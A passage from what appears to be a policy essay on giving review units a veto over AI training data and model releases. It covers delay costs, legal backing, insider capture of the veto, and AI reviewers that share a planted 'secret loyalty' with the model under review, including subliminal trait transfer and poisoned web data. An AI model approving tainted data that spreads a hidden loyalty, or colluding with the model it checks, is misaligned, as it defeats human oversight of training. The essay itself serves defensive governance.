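A developer that holds its models for review may lose ground to one that doesn't. Stix and colleagues explain that the loss could be large because a company that uses its best model to speed up its own research may build the next one sooner and extend its lead. Delay at the internal-use stage may therefore set a developer back the most, although a veto at that stage also does the most to contain a corrupted model.

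Good planning can reduce the delay. Reviewers can examine data lots while an earlier run is still training, and automatic hash checks take little time. If a developer finishes a major model every four months, a one-week hold takes up about 6 percent of the cycle, and researchers can do other work in the meantime. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their security measures would slow developers down, and want research to make them easier to use.

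An AI developer also loses time when it has to withdraw and retrain a bad model, just as Emergent lost time to rejected batches. But a developer might rush and get away with it, so self-interest alone is unlikely to make every company careful. A rule that applied to all the leading developers would work much better than appeals to caution.

In the United States, a drug maker that ignores its quality unit breaks the law. No equivalent rule covers AI developers, so one that ignored its review unit might break only its own policy. The government can still intervene, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. But outsiders can't tell whether a review unit would satisfy the government's testing framework, because it is unpublished. Officials reportedly finalized it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

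Developers could give the veto some legal force without waiting for Congress. If a company wrote the unit's veto into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, bypassing the unit could become a violation, at least until the company revised the framework. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and a government contract could similarly require the review unit's signature. The Accord leaves room for federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

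These are partial substitutes. A customer can refuse to buy a model but has no inspectors and no power over what the developer does internally.

### AI reviewers with the same fault

Human reviewers can't read millions of training examples, so they will rely on AI for most of the reading. If the reviewing model has the same secret loyalty as the model under review, it may approve data that passes that loyalty on. Adding more copies of the same reviewing model hardly helps, because they all fail together, just as two reviewers can when managers pressure them both.

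The loyalty might not be visible in the data. In an effect called subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another by training on text that seems unrelated to the trait. Banerjee and Aarne explain that this works only when both models share a base model, so they advise particular care with data that a model generates for its own training.

They also suggest that government users buy AI from several developers and have the different systems check each other's work. A review unit could likewise use another company's model as a checker, running a downloadable one on its own machines to avoid sending confidential data to a competitor. The two models might still share a fault, since developers train on much of the same web text and an attacker could have poisoned it. The unit should also test its AI reviewers with planted bad examples, have people read some of the data that the AI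 approved, and use ordinary software for checks that don't need AI.

### If insiders capture the veto

A review unit strong enough to overrule a chief executive is also a target for anyone who wants to misuse that power. Its head could block a model until the company agreed to some unrelated demand, or delay one team's work to help another. A foreign intelligence service might recruit a reviewer for the same reasons it would recruit an engineer.

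The best protection against a corrupt reviewer is to let the unit reject training data and checkpoints but not alter them. Planting a loyalty in a model requires changing its data, scoring programs or weights. A reviewer with read-only access to these could let a corrupted model through, but would need an accomplice on the training team to produce it. Deployment should require both the unit's key and the approval of the developer's managers.

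A series of rejections can still shape a model. If the researchers offer eight checkpoints, a captured unit could reject seven and approve the one that suits it best. This gives it much less control than writing the training data would, because it can only choose among models that others trained for honest reasons.

The veto over data lots is more dangerous than the veto over checkpoints, because a quality unit could make the model more obedient just by rejecting every lot that teaches it to refuse illegal orders. The developer could guard against this by recording the reason for each rejection, keeping the rejected lots and letting the outside auditor look for a pattern. Unless a tampering investigation requires secrecy, the researchers should see the reasons too, because they are the most likely to notice that something important is missing.

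The unit could also do damage by never reaching a decision. Approving the model automatically after a deadline would be a mistake, because managers could withhold documents until time ran out. It would be safer to send the dispute to the board committee and the auditor when the deadline passes, and to keep the hold in place while they review it. The veto should never apply to withdrawing a model, because the company must be able to shut down a deployed model that turns out to be dangerous without the unit's permission.
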